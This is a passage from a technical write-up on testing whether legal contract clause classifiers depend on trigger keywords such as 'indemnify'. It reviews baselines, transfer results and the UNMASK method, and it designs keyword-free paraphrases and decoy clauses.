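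DistilBERT scored 0.52 when transferred to the outside dataset and 0.53 when trained on it. These scores are probably close because DistilBERT learned poorly from that small dataset, where it again failed on rare labels, and not because it transfers almost perfectly. Logistic regression scored much higher on the same data, so DistilBERT's 0.53 is a poor measure of what was achievable.

The remaining gap for logistic regression, from 0.76 to 0.48, has at least three possible causes.

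The people who drafted the outside NDAs may have used different words for the same promises, and this is the difference that matters for keyword reliance.

A single label can also cover clauses with different meanings. Tuggener and colleagues found this with "consequences of termination", which may require a party to destroy confidential data under an NDA but to uninstall the software under a software licence. DistilBERT's F1 on this label was only about 0.30, as it was on data security and liquidated damages. A classifier can fail on such a label even if it recognises every paraphrase of the clauses it saw in training.

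Finally, LEDGAR labels whole paragraphs, while the outside annotators labelled sentences. The average length fell from 124 tokens to 30 (a token is a word or punctuation mark). A paragraph on termination might begin "Either party may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' notice" and continue "Each party shall then return all copies." A classifier given the whole paragraph can use the word "terminate", but one given only the second sentence cannot. Splitting paragraphs therefore removes trigger words from many examples even if nobody rewrites the text.

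Tuggener and colleagues did not run experiments to separate these causes. Splitting LEDGAR's paragraphs into sentences would measure the effect of length, and having the company's annotators relabel whole paragraphs would measure the effect of label meaning. Isolating the effect of wording would require a paraphrase test, which rewrites provisions while keeping their length and category the same.

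DistilBERT reached an F1 of about 0.80 on severability, waivers, amendments and several other labels, even though those examples were also single sentences, so the change of length can't explain every failure. But different drafters probably use the same few words for these clauses, and a classifier that relied on those words would also transfer well. Good transfer on "waivers" is therefore not evidence that a classifier can recognise a waiver worded differently.

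### What a strong word-count baseline can establish

LexGLUE, a collection of seven legal datasets, contains a simplified version of LEDGAR with 80,000 provisions and the 100 most common labels. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) split this version by date, using provisions from 2016 and 2017 for training and 10,000 from 2019 for testing. Their baseline is a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, adds up one weight per feature. Its features are the TF-IDF values of words and of phrases up to three words long, so it can learn a single weight for "hold harmless".

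The baseline scored 87.0 micro-F1 and 81.4 macro-F1 on LEDGAR. Seven transformer models, the family of neural networks that includes BERT, scored 87.6 to 88.3 micro-F1 and 81.8 to 83.1 macro-F1. Two of the seven had been pre-trained on legal text. The models date from 2018 to 2021, but the gap persisted in later work. Singh and colleagues surveyed studies up to October 2024 and put the advantage of BERT-type models on this dataset at roughly 1 to 3 points.

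The same baseline does badly on CaseHOLD, another LexGLUE task. CaseHOLD gives a model a passage from a US court decision and asks which of five short summaries states the ruling that the passage cites. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The baseline scored 22.4, and the transformers scored from 70.8 to 75.4. So the baseline's success on LEDGAR reflects a property of that dataset, where words and short phrases are enough to reach almost the best score.

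The published scores do not show that BERT relies on those words. Each provision in this version has exactly one label, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. The baseline got 1,300 of the 10,000 test provisions wrong, and BERT got 1,240 wrong. From these scores alone, the two could differ in correctness on as few as 60 provisions, if the baseline made all of BERT's errors too, or as many as 2,540, if they had no errors in common. Even identical errors would not prove that the two use the same evidence.

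A classifier that recognises legal effect gives the same answers on standard wording as one that matches keywords. Only tests with keyword-free paraphrases and decoys, which contain the keywords but lack the legal effect, could distinguish the two.

On CaseHOLD, word counts barely beat guessing, so the transformers must be using something else, although that could be another shortcut. Word counts alone could explain a neural model's success only where a word-count baseline also does well.

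Nor does a strong baseline show that a classifier depends on one word, since a clause without "indemnify" may still contain other standard phrases.

Micro-F1 can also hide poor performance on rare categories. *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification* (2025) reports that a few labels dominate both LEDGAR and UNFAIR-ToS, LexGLUE's dataset of potentially unfair terms of service. On UNFAIR-ToS, BERT beat the baseline by only 0.9 points in micro-F1 (95.6 against 94.7) but by 6.3 in macro-F1 (81.3 against 75.0). Measuring how well word counts work for a rare type of clause requires that type's own score.

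*Baszta* (2026) compares TF-IDF logistic regression with HerBERT, a Polish BERT-type model, on detecting several kinds of unsafe Polish text. Logistic regression scored 0.868 macro-F1 on validation data and 0.462 on an outside test set, while HerBERT scored 0.911 and 0.496. HerBERT kept a small lead, but both models lost nearly half their score. The task isn't contract classification, so the study supports only the general point that a neural model's high score can fall almost as much on new data as a word-count model's.

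### Lawyers' keyword lists against BERT

LEDGAR's label-name rule is a poor substitute for the keywords a lawyer would choose. Braun and Matthes (2022), in *Clause Topic Classification in German and English Standard Form Contracts*, ran a fairer comparison. They collected 5,020 German and 1,040 English clauses from the terms and conditions of online shops and labelled them with 23 topics, such as delivery, warranty and withdrawal. When annotators disagreed on a label, consumer-protection lawyers decided it. The lawyers also wrote keyword rules for each topic. These rules could require several words together or exclude clauses that contained a certain word.

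| Classifier | German precision | German recall | German F1 | English precision | English recall | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' keyword rules | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TF-IDF logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

In German, the lawyers' rules found as large a share of the relevant clauses as logistic regression did. Logistic regression did better overall because it raised fewer false flags, which suggests that it had learned when a keyword was only mentioned in passing. In both languages, BERT's advantage over logistic regression was almost entirely in recall. BERT could have recognised wordings that logistic regression missed. At least in German, where BERT's precision was slightly lower, the advantage could also have come from trading some precision for recall.

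Braun and Matthes attribute the high German scores partly to compound nouns. German has single words for "right of withdrawal" ("Widerrufsrecht") and "transfer of risk" ("Gefahrenübergang"), and each clearly indicates its topic. The larger German dataset probably helped the trained classifiers too, but it can't explain why the lawyers' rules also did better in German, since those rules needed no training.

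Headings may also have made the task easier. Nearly all the German clauses and 95% of the English ones had a clause or paragraph title, and Braun and Matthes used both the titles and the text as input to logistic regression. A keyword removed from a clause's body could therefore still appear in its title.

The keyword rules did much worse when the categories were finer. On 37 subtopics, such as the cost or time of delivery, their F1 fell to 0.64 in German and 0.43 in English, while BERT scored 0.86 and 0.73. The word "delivery" identifies the topic but doesn't distinguish cost from time, just as "terminate" doesn't separate the termination rights described earlier.

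They also tried the German BERT classifier on the terms of three large banks. Only 71 of the 214 clauses covered topics the classifier had learned. It found nearly all the relevant labels, with a recall of 0.97, but its precision was only 0.28. For payment, its precision was 0.16, which means it flagged almost 90 clauses when only 14 were on that topic. Bank terms mention payments in clauses on many other subjects, so some of these errors may resemble errors on decoys. But the classifier had been trained only on shop terms and had no category for banking matters such as deposit protection, which could also explain many of the false flags.

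Classifiers can identify a clause's topic more easily than its legal effect. In *AGB-DE*, Braun and Matthes (2024) tested whether classifiers could identify void clauses in German consumer contracts, and no approach scored above an F1 of 0.54. Their error analysis suggests that interpreting complex clauses was a main difficulty. The 0.91 score on topics comes from different data with a different class balance, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat that score as evidence of legal understanding.

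### When trigger words transfer

*Classifying Semantic Types of Legal Sentences* (2018) shows why a classifier can do well on a new type of document and still depend on particular words. Glaser, Scepankova and Matthes trained classifiers on 601 sentences of German tenancy law and tested them on rental agreements. The classifiers labeled each sentence by its function, such as duty, permission, prohibition or definition.

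The best portable model, an ensemble of decision trees, scored an F1 of 0.827 on the statute and 0.825 on 169 sentences from rental agreements. It scored 0.720 when the rental set was extended to 312 sentences, so it must have done much worse on the added sentences, and the tiny drop on the first 169 was partly luck. A model of the same kind trained on the rental agreements scored 0.713, so training on the right type of document didn't help with so little data. A support vector machine using plain word counts fell from 0.828 on the statute to 0.670 on the 312 sentences.

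In one of Glaser and colleagues' support vector machines, the words with the largest weights for permissions were the verbs "können" (can), "berechtigen" (entitle) and "dürfen" (may). For duties, they included "muss" (must), "verpflichten" (oblige) and the particle "zu" (to), as in "zu zahlen", "to be paid". Removing very common words before training lowered a support vector machine's F1 on the statute from 0.826 to 0.735. Trigger words can therefore be short, ordinary words that a tester looking for legal jargon would overlook.

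German statutes and rental agreements both use these words, so a classifier that relies on them can work on either. Testing on a new document type reveals keyword reliance only if the new documents use different words.

### The closest work from 2025 and 2026

More recent contract research has mostly addressed other questions. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* has a clause-retrieval task with 45 clause types, in which a model must match clauses to a definition without having seen examples. The task uses two "highly representative" clauses of each type from online clause databases. These clauses are likely to contain the standard wording, so a model may be able to match them by keywords rather than by legal effect.

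*A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to divide NDAs into segments and a trained transformer to classify them. The problem of paragraphs and sentences returns in such systems, because the first stage determines whether a sentence reaches the classifier together with its trigger word. *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation* adds a retrieved clause to the classifier's input. Its search first selects 20 candidates by TF-IDF and then compares them by meaning, so the candidates for a keyword-free paraphrase could easily be clauses of another type.

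*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) alters contracts to introduce contradictions, and its evaluators reject changes that are merely cosmetic or stylistic. Such a dataset can test whether a model detects a change in legal effect, but not whether it recognises the same effect in new words, which is what a paraphrase would test.

Some contract data contain natural paraphrases. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) learned written rules from ContractNLI. Under one of them, a statement counts as supported by an NDA even if the contract words the duty differently. For example, "oral or written form" covers information "verbally conveyed". This suggests that differences in wording matter in ContractNLI, but it doesn't show how well a classifier does when its trigger words are missing. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) measures how much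 prompted language models change their answers after paraphrasing, but on human-rights cases.

Researchers also studied deliberate attacks on legal text classifiers in 2022 and 2023. These studies do not replace a paraphrase test, because an attack can succeed even if the altered text no longer has the same legal effect.

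## Finding the trigger words and confirming that the model uses them

To write an indemnity clause without its trigger words, a tester has to know which words those are. "Indemnify" is an obvious guess, but the classifier may also depend on "hold harmless" or on an ordinary word that a lawyer wouldn't suspect. A word that is correlated with a category in the training data also isn't necessarily one that the trained model uses. The tester therefore counts words in the training clauses to find candidates, then edits clauses and measures how the model's output changes.

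### Counting words

The tester takes one category at a time, lists the words and short phrases in the training clauses, and counts related forms such as "indemnified" and "indemnity" together. Three figures describe how closely a word goes with the category. For "indemnify" in the invented corpus of 10,000 clauses, they are:

- Coverage, the share of the category's clauses that contain the word: 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
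- Precision, the share of the clauses containing the word that belong to the category: 950 of 1,040, or 91.3%.
- The odds ratio, which divides the odds of an indemnity when the word is present (950 to 90) by the odds when it is absent (50 to 8,910). This gives (950 × 8,910) / (50 × 90), or about 1,881. A word unrelated to the category would have an odds ratio of 1.

Three more invented words show why one figure is not enough.

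| Word | Indemnities with it | Other clauses with it | Coverage | Precision | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "indemnify" | 950 | 90 | 95% | 91.3% | 1,881 |
| "losses" | 600 | 600 | 60% | 50% | 21 |
| "shall" | 900 | 7,200 | 90% | 11.1% | 2.25 |
| "Acme" (a party) | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% | about 99 |

"Shall" has high coverage but is almost useless to a classifier, because clauses containing it are indemnities about as often as clauses in general, 10% of which are. "Acme" has perfect precision but occurs in only five clauses. Calculating its odds ratio would require dividing by zero, so the table uses the common fix of adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. An odds ratio of 1,881 here means that the probability of an indemnity rises from 0.6% to 91.3%, which makes it about 160 times as likely, not 1,881 times.

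Rare words can reach high precision by chance. Du and colleagues selected words that occurred at least three times and had the same label at least 80% of the time. This rule selected 15,866 words, over a quarter of the vocabulary in their main training set. One was "float", which occurred five times, always with the same label. About 58% of the training examples had one label and 42% the other, so a word that occurs in three examples and is unrelated to the label has a 27% chance of meeting the threshold.

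Someone who knows contracts then has to decide which words on the list the classifier should ignore. *Informativeness and Invariance* argues that no statistic can identify harmful correlations unless it is combined with knowledge of the subject. In its example, the reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with favourable reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. "Acme" is like "pizza", so a classifier should ignore it. "Indemnify" is closer to "amazing" because it keeps its meaning in other contracts, even if some drafters never use it.

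### A baseline that sees only the keywords

A keyword-only baseline is a small classifier, such as logistic regression, whose only inputs are the presence or absence of each shortlisted word. If the shortlist is just "indemnify", the baseline is the one-word rule, which has an F1 of 0.93. If a full model scores 0.95 on the same clauses, the two scores don't show how much it has learned beyond that word.

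Training a second baseline on every word except "indemnify" is worthwhile. If it still scores 0.90, standard indemnities contain other cues that could replace the keyword, and the baseline's largest weights show which. A paraphrase that keeps those cues would be too easy a test, because the model could use them to classify the clause without the keyword.

Only the clauses that the one-word rule gets wrong can distinguish it from an accurate model, and a random test set of 1,000 clauses has about 14 of them. Cross-validation lets the tester use all 140 in the corpus. The tester splits the corpus into ten parts, trains a model on nine and scores the tenth, and repeats this until every clause has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Clauses from the same contract should stay in the same part, as should near-copies from other contracts.

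### Clauses where the word and the category disagree

The 50 indemnities without the word "indemnify" are the keyword-absent subset. Suppose the model finds 931 of the 950 indemnities that contain the word (98%) but only 20 of these 50 (40%). Keyword reliance would produce this gap, which can be measured without writing any new clauses.

However, there are only 50 of these clauses, so the true figure could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. They may also be unusual in other ways, such as being fragments of longer provisions, and some may not be indemnities. If annotators wrongly labelled 0.2% of the 9,000 other clauses as indemnities, that would be 18 clauses, and nearly all of them would end up in this subset. A lawyer should reread all 50 before anyone draws conclusions from them.

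Now suppose that, of the 9,000 clauses that are not indemnities, the model mislabels as indemnities 54 of the 90 that contain the word (60%) and 89 of the 8,910 that don't (1%). This gap is far too large to be chance, so the model over-predicts indemnity when the word is present.

The cause is still uncertain, because clauses that mention indemnification also tend to mention losses, liability and third-party claims, and the model may be reacting to those. Joshi and colleagues had the same problem with HANS, where word overlap was not the only possible cause of the errors. A partial check is to look at clauses that mention losses and third-party claims but not indemnification. If the model wrongly flags half of those as well, the keyword explains few of the errors. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model misses paraphrases, since a model could misclassify every cross-reference and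 still recognise "will pay whatever Customer loses".

### Editing the word out

To isolate the word, the tester changes it and compares the model's probability before and after:

Δp = p(indemnity | edited clause) − p(indemnity | original clause)

In many decoys, the trigger word is easy to delete without changing the clause's meaning. For example, the decoy in the opening section ends with "under Section 9 (Indemnification)", and deleting the bracketed heading leaves a grammatical clause with the same legal effect. If the probability then falls from 0.72 to 0.05, the word "Indemnification" caused the false flag.

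Simply deleting the trigger word doesn't work on a real indemnity. Cutting "indemnify" from "Supplier shall indemnify and hold harmless Customer" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so a drop in probability could come from the broken grammar. Deleting "hold harmless" as well removes the promise. The tester has to reword the promise instead, and someone has to confirm that the new wording still makes it.

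Removing one word at a time can also hide reliance. Suppose the model scores a clause at 0.98, a rewording without "indemnify" at 0.94, one without "hold harmless" at 0.96, and one with neither at 0.30. Separate tests would suggest that the model relies on neither phrase, although the score stays high only when at least one is present. The tester should therefore remove triggers both individually and together.

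### UNMASK, an automated version

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated most of this procedure. Their candidates are not limited to single words, because each is a pattern written as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. They applied the system mainly to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the inference dataset MNLI, which has three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It works as follows:

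1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples, 5,000 in all, without their labels and proposes patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each line of code matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates. This cut 625 proposals to 172.
2. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely so uneven a split would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the 5% level by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction therefore tightens the threshold so that no more than 5% of the patterns that pass should be false discoveries, on average.
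3. The system repeats the tests on the 30% of examples it held back, ranks the survivors by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.
4. It screens each pattern on examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, which is the 54-of-90 comparison above.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out. The code confirms that it has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label, to check that the label has survived. A pattern counts as confirmed if the probability of its label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

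All ten patterns passed the screening for both models, but editing confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. It confirmed the same patterns in all three training runs.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
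| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Follows | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | Yes | No |
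| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | Contradicts | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | No | No |

The drops evidently reflect BERT's behavior, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points on the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. Those patterns are good evidence that two models trained on the same data can use different cues, so a list of trigger words for one clause classifier does not carry over to another.

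The last row is weaker evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it to show that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. But the average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two confirmed patterns, and they acknowledge that the test, with only 27 edited pairs, had little statistical power. "Not confirmed" here may just mean that there were too few examples, which will often be the case for rare trigger words in contracts.

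The edits themselves can introduce error. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept their label: 49 of 50 on comments and 45 of 50 on inference pairs. The five failures on inference pairs were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely". But if one edit in ten changes the label and the model's probability rightly drops by 50 points each time, those edits alone produce an average drop of 5 points, which passes the 3-point threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava also use one edit to remove patterns that occur together, so, as they point out, the drop is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

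### Patterns in toxic comments and reviews

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, the system again kept ten patterns, and editing the comments confirmed that both models used all ten. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine were still confirmed for BERT. Six of the ten contained identity terms, covering six of the eight groups the dataset's annotators had marked. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. It lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points in one training run, even though the edits were supposed to keep the comment toxic.

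The word "indemnify" is real evidence for its label, as insults are for theirs. Editing a text can therefore confirm that a model uses a word, but not that the model is wrong to use it.

On two sets of film reviews, editing did not confirm that BERT relied on any of the suspected trigger words. The statistical stages had picked out words such as "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five patterns on one dataset and eight on the other had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 and 0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words correlate with sentiment by expressing it. That explanation doesn't fit the insults, which also express what the label measures. Reviews may contain so many signs of the writer's opinion that BERT can classify them without any particular one, but this is hard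 to tell from one training run of one model.

Nevertheless, a good clause classifier should produce the same result as in the review test, where predictions hardly changed after edits that removed strong evidence but kept the meaning. An indemnity is often a single sentence with one or two obvious cues, so a clause classifier has less evidence left when those cues are removed.

### Retraining with the patterns

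Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. On the word-overlap test HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to as high as 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points to 78.6%. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, so BERT was still poor after retraining. The best method trains the model alongside a weak one that receives only the patterns, and it gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

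For CivilComments, they report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities). Retraining only the last layer, on data balanced using the patterns, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% in 2023 using groups that people had labelled by hand.

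With the same retraining, BERT scored 64.8% using a simple list of the ten words most associated with the labels, or 68.2% after the candidates had gone through the same statistical tests. With a different retraining method, the simple list did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%). Counting words is therefore a reasonable first step, especially for contracts, where the suspected triggers are mainly words.

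### What would have to change for contracts

UNMASK's optional filter would probably remove "indemnify" from the list. It drops any pattern that covers more than 90% of a label's examples, on the theory that such a pattern is part of the label's definition, and "indemnify" covers 95% of the indemnities in the invented corpus. On MNLI the filter removed nothing, because the broadest pattern covered 88.5%. In contracts, the words that cover most of a category are the ones a tester most needs to examine, so the filter should be off.

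The prompt is another obstacle. It asks GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task, and a language model could reasonably leave out "indemnify" for that reason. Several of the Python patterns split a text at spaces and look for exact words, so "never," with a comma does not count as "never". A version for contracts would also have to catch "indemnified" and "indemnity". Otherwise, an edited clause could be counted as keyword-free while still containing a form of the trigger word.

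Testing on held-out data does not filter out coincidental patterns that run through a whole dataset. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the statistical stages to human ratings of chatbot answers, one of the patterns that survived was the presence of Harry Potter house names. The name of a party that appears in many contracts could survive in the same way if those contracts fall on both sides of the split.

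Law firms may not want to send contracts to an outside service. Ravuru and Srivastava reran the discovery stages with gpt-oss-120b, a model that a firm can run on its own computers. Its proposals included nine of the original ten patterns. They did not repeat the editing stage with this model.

### Word-importance scores

Importance scores rate how much each word in a text contributes to the prediction, and they require no rewritten clauses. Du and colleagues used LIME, which masks random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The words on their list ranked among the top four contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third. The texts averaged only about ten words, so a top-four rank is weak evidence that the model relies on a word.

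Different methods can also disagree about the same model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label and confirmed that the models had learned them. The table gives the share of short film reviews in which each method ranked a single planted token first. An LSTM is an older type of neural network. A gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's vector.

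| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| LIME, 3,000 maskings | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A tester who chose gradient times input for its perfect score on the LSTM would miss most of the planted tokens in BERT. Even on the LSTM, its score fell to 0.35 on longer reviews when the shortcut needed two tokens together. LIME did worse on average when it erased words than when it masked them, which is another reason to distrust plain deletion. Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient for BERT, but they trained each model only once.

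Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanation methods often failed to reveal a cue, such as a blurred background, when the user did not already know to look for it. Some methods also pointed to cues that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

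Even if the scores are accurate, a high score for "indemnify" doesn't show whether the model needs the word or treats it as one clue among several. The scores are more useful for finding other candidate words. If "Section" or a party's name keeps scoring highly in clauses that the model wrongly flags, the tester can count its occurrences and edit it out, as with any other candidate.

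## Writing the test clauses: paraphrases without the keyword and decoys with it

Once testers know which words a classifier relies on, they write clauses that separate those words from the legal effect they usually signal. They first need a written specification for each category. Without one, two people rewriting the same indemnity may disagree about whether the result is still an indemnity, and neither can check that every trigger word is gone.

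### The category specification

The specification states the legal effect that defines the category (who owes what to whom, and when) and lists the words that a keyword-free clause may not contain. For indemnity, it might read:

- Effect: if a stated event happens, one party must bear the loss that it causes another party.
- Exceptions: a promise to pay only for one's own breach of the contract is not an indemnity, and neither is a clause that merely refers to an indemnity elsewhere.
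- Barred words: every form of "indemnify", including "indemnity", "indemnification" and "indemnitee", plus "hold harmless" and "save harmless".
- Barred headings and defined terms: "Indemnification", "Indemnified Party", "Indemnified Losses".

The exceptions deserve care because many decoys come from them. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* presents its learned rules similarly, with a trigger pattern, exceptions and examples. In one of its cases, a language model without the rules predicted that a patient would be readmitted to hospital, because the discharge notes mentioned suspected cancer and a planned oncology visit. The system trained with the rules correctly predicted no readmission, because the patient was stable and had not started treatment, which is an exception to the rule.

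Searching for the stem "indemn" finds every form of the word. Other stems are less convenient. "Terminat" misses "terminable", while "termin" also finds "determine". That match is usually harmless, but "determine" can mean "terminate" in English leases. The search should cover everything the classifier receives, including the heading.

The list can also become too long. "Losses" and "claims" are associated with indemnities too, but a drafter can hardly promise to cover a loss without referring to it somehow. It is better to keep such words in the paraphrase and make sure they also appear in the control paraphrase and some of the decoys.

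### Four versions of each clause

The opening section compared standard wording with a control paraphrase and a keyword-free one. A full test set adds a fourth version, which keeps the standard wording and replaces only the keyword.

| | Standard structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| With the keyword | Standard wording: "Supplier shall indemnify Customer for any losses arising from third-party claims caused by Supplier's work." | Control paraphrase: "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will indemnify Customer for whatever it loses." |
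| Without the keyword | Keyword replaced: "Supplier shall compensate Customer for any losses arising from third-party claims caused by Supplier's work." | Keyword-free paraphrase: "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will pay Customer whatever it loses." |

The standard wording here omits "hold harmless", which appears in the opening section's version. If the original had two triggers and the control kept only one, a difference in their results could come from the missing trigger or from the new structure. It is simplest to start from a clause with one trigger and test "hold harmless" in a separate set.

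Each comparison changes one thing:

- From standard wording to keyword replaced, only the keyword changes. A classifier that fails here needs the word even when the rest of the sentence looks like a typical indemnity. Passing is weak evidence, because "compensate" is so close in meaning.
- From standard wording to control paraphrase, the structure changes and the keyword stays. Failure suggests that unfamiliar sentences are a problem in general.
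- From control to keyword-free paraphrase, the keyword disappears from a sentence that is already unfamiliar. This is the most direct test of whether the classifier recognises the promise without its usual name.
- From keyword replaced to keyword-free paraphrase, the structure changes while the keyword is absent. A classifier that passes the first and fails the second was probably relying on the rest of the standard sentence.

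The fourth version helps to test a classifier that accepts either of two cues. Suppose the classifier recognises an indemnity from the keyword or from the phrase "losses arising from third-party claims". It gets the first three versions right and fails only the keyword-free paraphrase. Without the keyword-replaced version, a tester would attribute the failure to the missing keyword alone.

The easiest way to get a closely matched control is to write the keyword-free clause first, then add the keyword with as few other changes as possible.

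### Rewriting operations

Five operations cover most of the rewriting.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the term into its effect | "Supplier shall indemnify Customer against third-party claims." | "If a third party makes a claim against Customer, Supplier shall pay whatever the claim costs Customer." |
| Change the voice | "Supplier shall pay any such loss." | "Any such loss shall be paid by Supplier." |
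| Reorder | "Either party may end this Agreement if the other becomes insolvent." | "If one party becomes insolvent, the other may end this Agreement." |
| Split the sentence | "Supplier shall pay for any loss that its work causes Customer." | "Supplier's work may cause Customer a loss. Supplier shall pay for it." |
| Redraft in plain language | "Supplier shall bear all costs incurred by Customer in consequence thereof." | "We will cover what this costs you." |

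Unpacking is the only operation that reliably removes the keyword. Changing the voice gives "Customer shall be indemnified by Supplier", which still contains the keyword's stem, and a plain-language drafter may keep the word too. The other operations make the clause less familiar, so the tester should apply them to both the control and the keyword-free paraphrase. If a clause is split, the classifier must receive all its parts as a single input.

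Switching between active and passive voice can cause errors even when no keyword is missing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that classify whether two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on ordinary test data. On pairs with the same meaning, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", BERT was wrong 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%. On pairs with different meanings, such as "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", they were wrong 97.4% and 100% of the time. A model that compared only the order of the names would make both kinds of error.

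### Sets for termination, assignment and governing law

The same design works for other categories. The three below are termination for convenience, restrictions on assignment (transferring one's rights under the contract to someone else), and governing law. The last row gives a decoy for each.

| Version | Termination for convenience | Restriction on assignment | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
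| Standard wording | "Either party may terminate this Agreement at any time on 30 days' written notice." | "Supplier may not assign its rights under this Agreement to anyone without Customer's prior written consent." | "This Agreement is governed by the laws of Delaware." |
| Keyword replaced | "Either party may end this Agreement at any time on 30 days' written notice." | "Supplier may not pass its rights under this Agreement to anyone without Customer's prior written consent." | "This Agreement is subject to the legal rules of Delaware." |
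| Control paraphrase | "A party that no longer wishes to continue need only write to the other, and this Agreement will terminate 30 days later." | "If Supplier wants to assign its rights under this Agreement to someone else, Customer must agree in writing first." | "Wherever a dispute about this Agreement is heard, the laws of Delaware govern the outcome." |
| Keyword-free paraphrase | "A party that no longer wishes to continue need only write to the other, and this Agreement will come to an end 30 days later." | "If Supplier wants someone else to have its rights under this Agreement, Customer must agree in writing first." | "Wherever a dispute about this Agreement is heard, the legal rules of Delaware decide the outcome." |
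| Decoy | "Each party shall keep the other's information secret for three years after this Agreement terminates." | "Supplier shall assign two engineers to the project." | "Supplier is a company organised under the laws of Delaware and governed by a board of five directors." |

For termination, the barred list also needs several phrases that often appear alongside "terminate". *ACORD* prints five real termination-for-convenience clauses, and all of them contain "terminate" together with "for any reason", "without cause" or something similar. A paraphrase that dropped "terminate" but kept "without cause" would still contain an obvious cue. The set above avoids these phrases even in the standard wording, so that there is only one trigger to remove.

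"Transfer" would be the natural replacement for "assign", but contracts often forbid a party to "assign or transfer" its rights, so the classifier may treat "transfer" as a keyword too. "Hand over this Agreement" is ambiguous because it could mean giving someone the document, which belongs under confidentiality.

The main risk in the governing-law set is writing a paraphrase that belongs to a neighbouring category. "The courts of Delaware will decide any dispute" specifies where a lawsuit takes place, not which law applies. The opening words "Wherever a dispute about this Agreement is heard" prevent this confusion, but "dispute" and "heard" are also common in clauses about courts and could mislead a classifier. Both paraphrases contain these words, so comparing them is still fair. "Delaware" may also trigger the governing-law label, which is one reason to include it in the decoy.

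### Where the paraphrases come from

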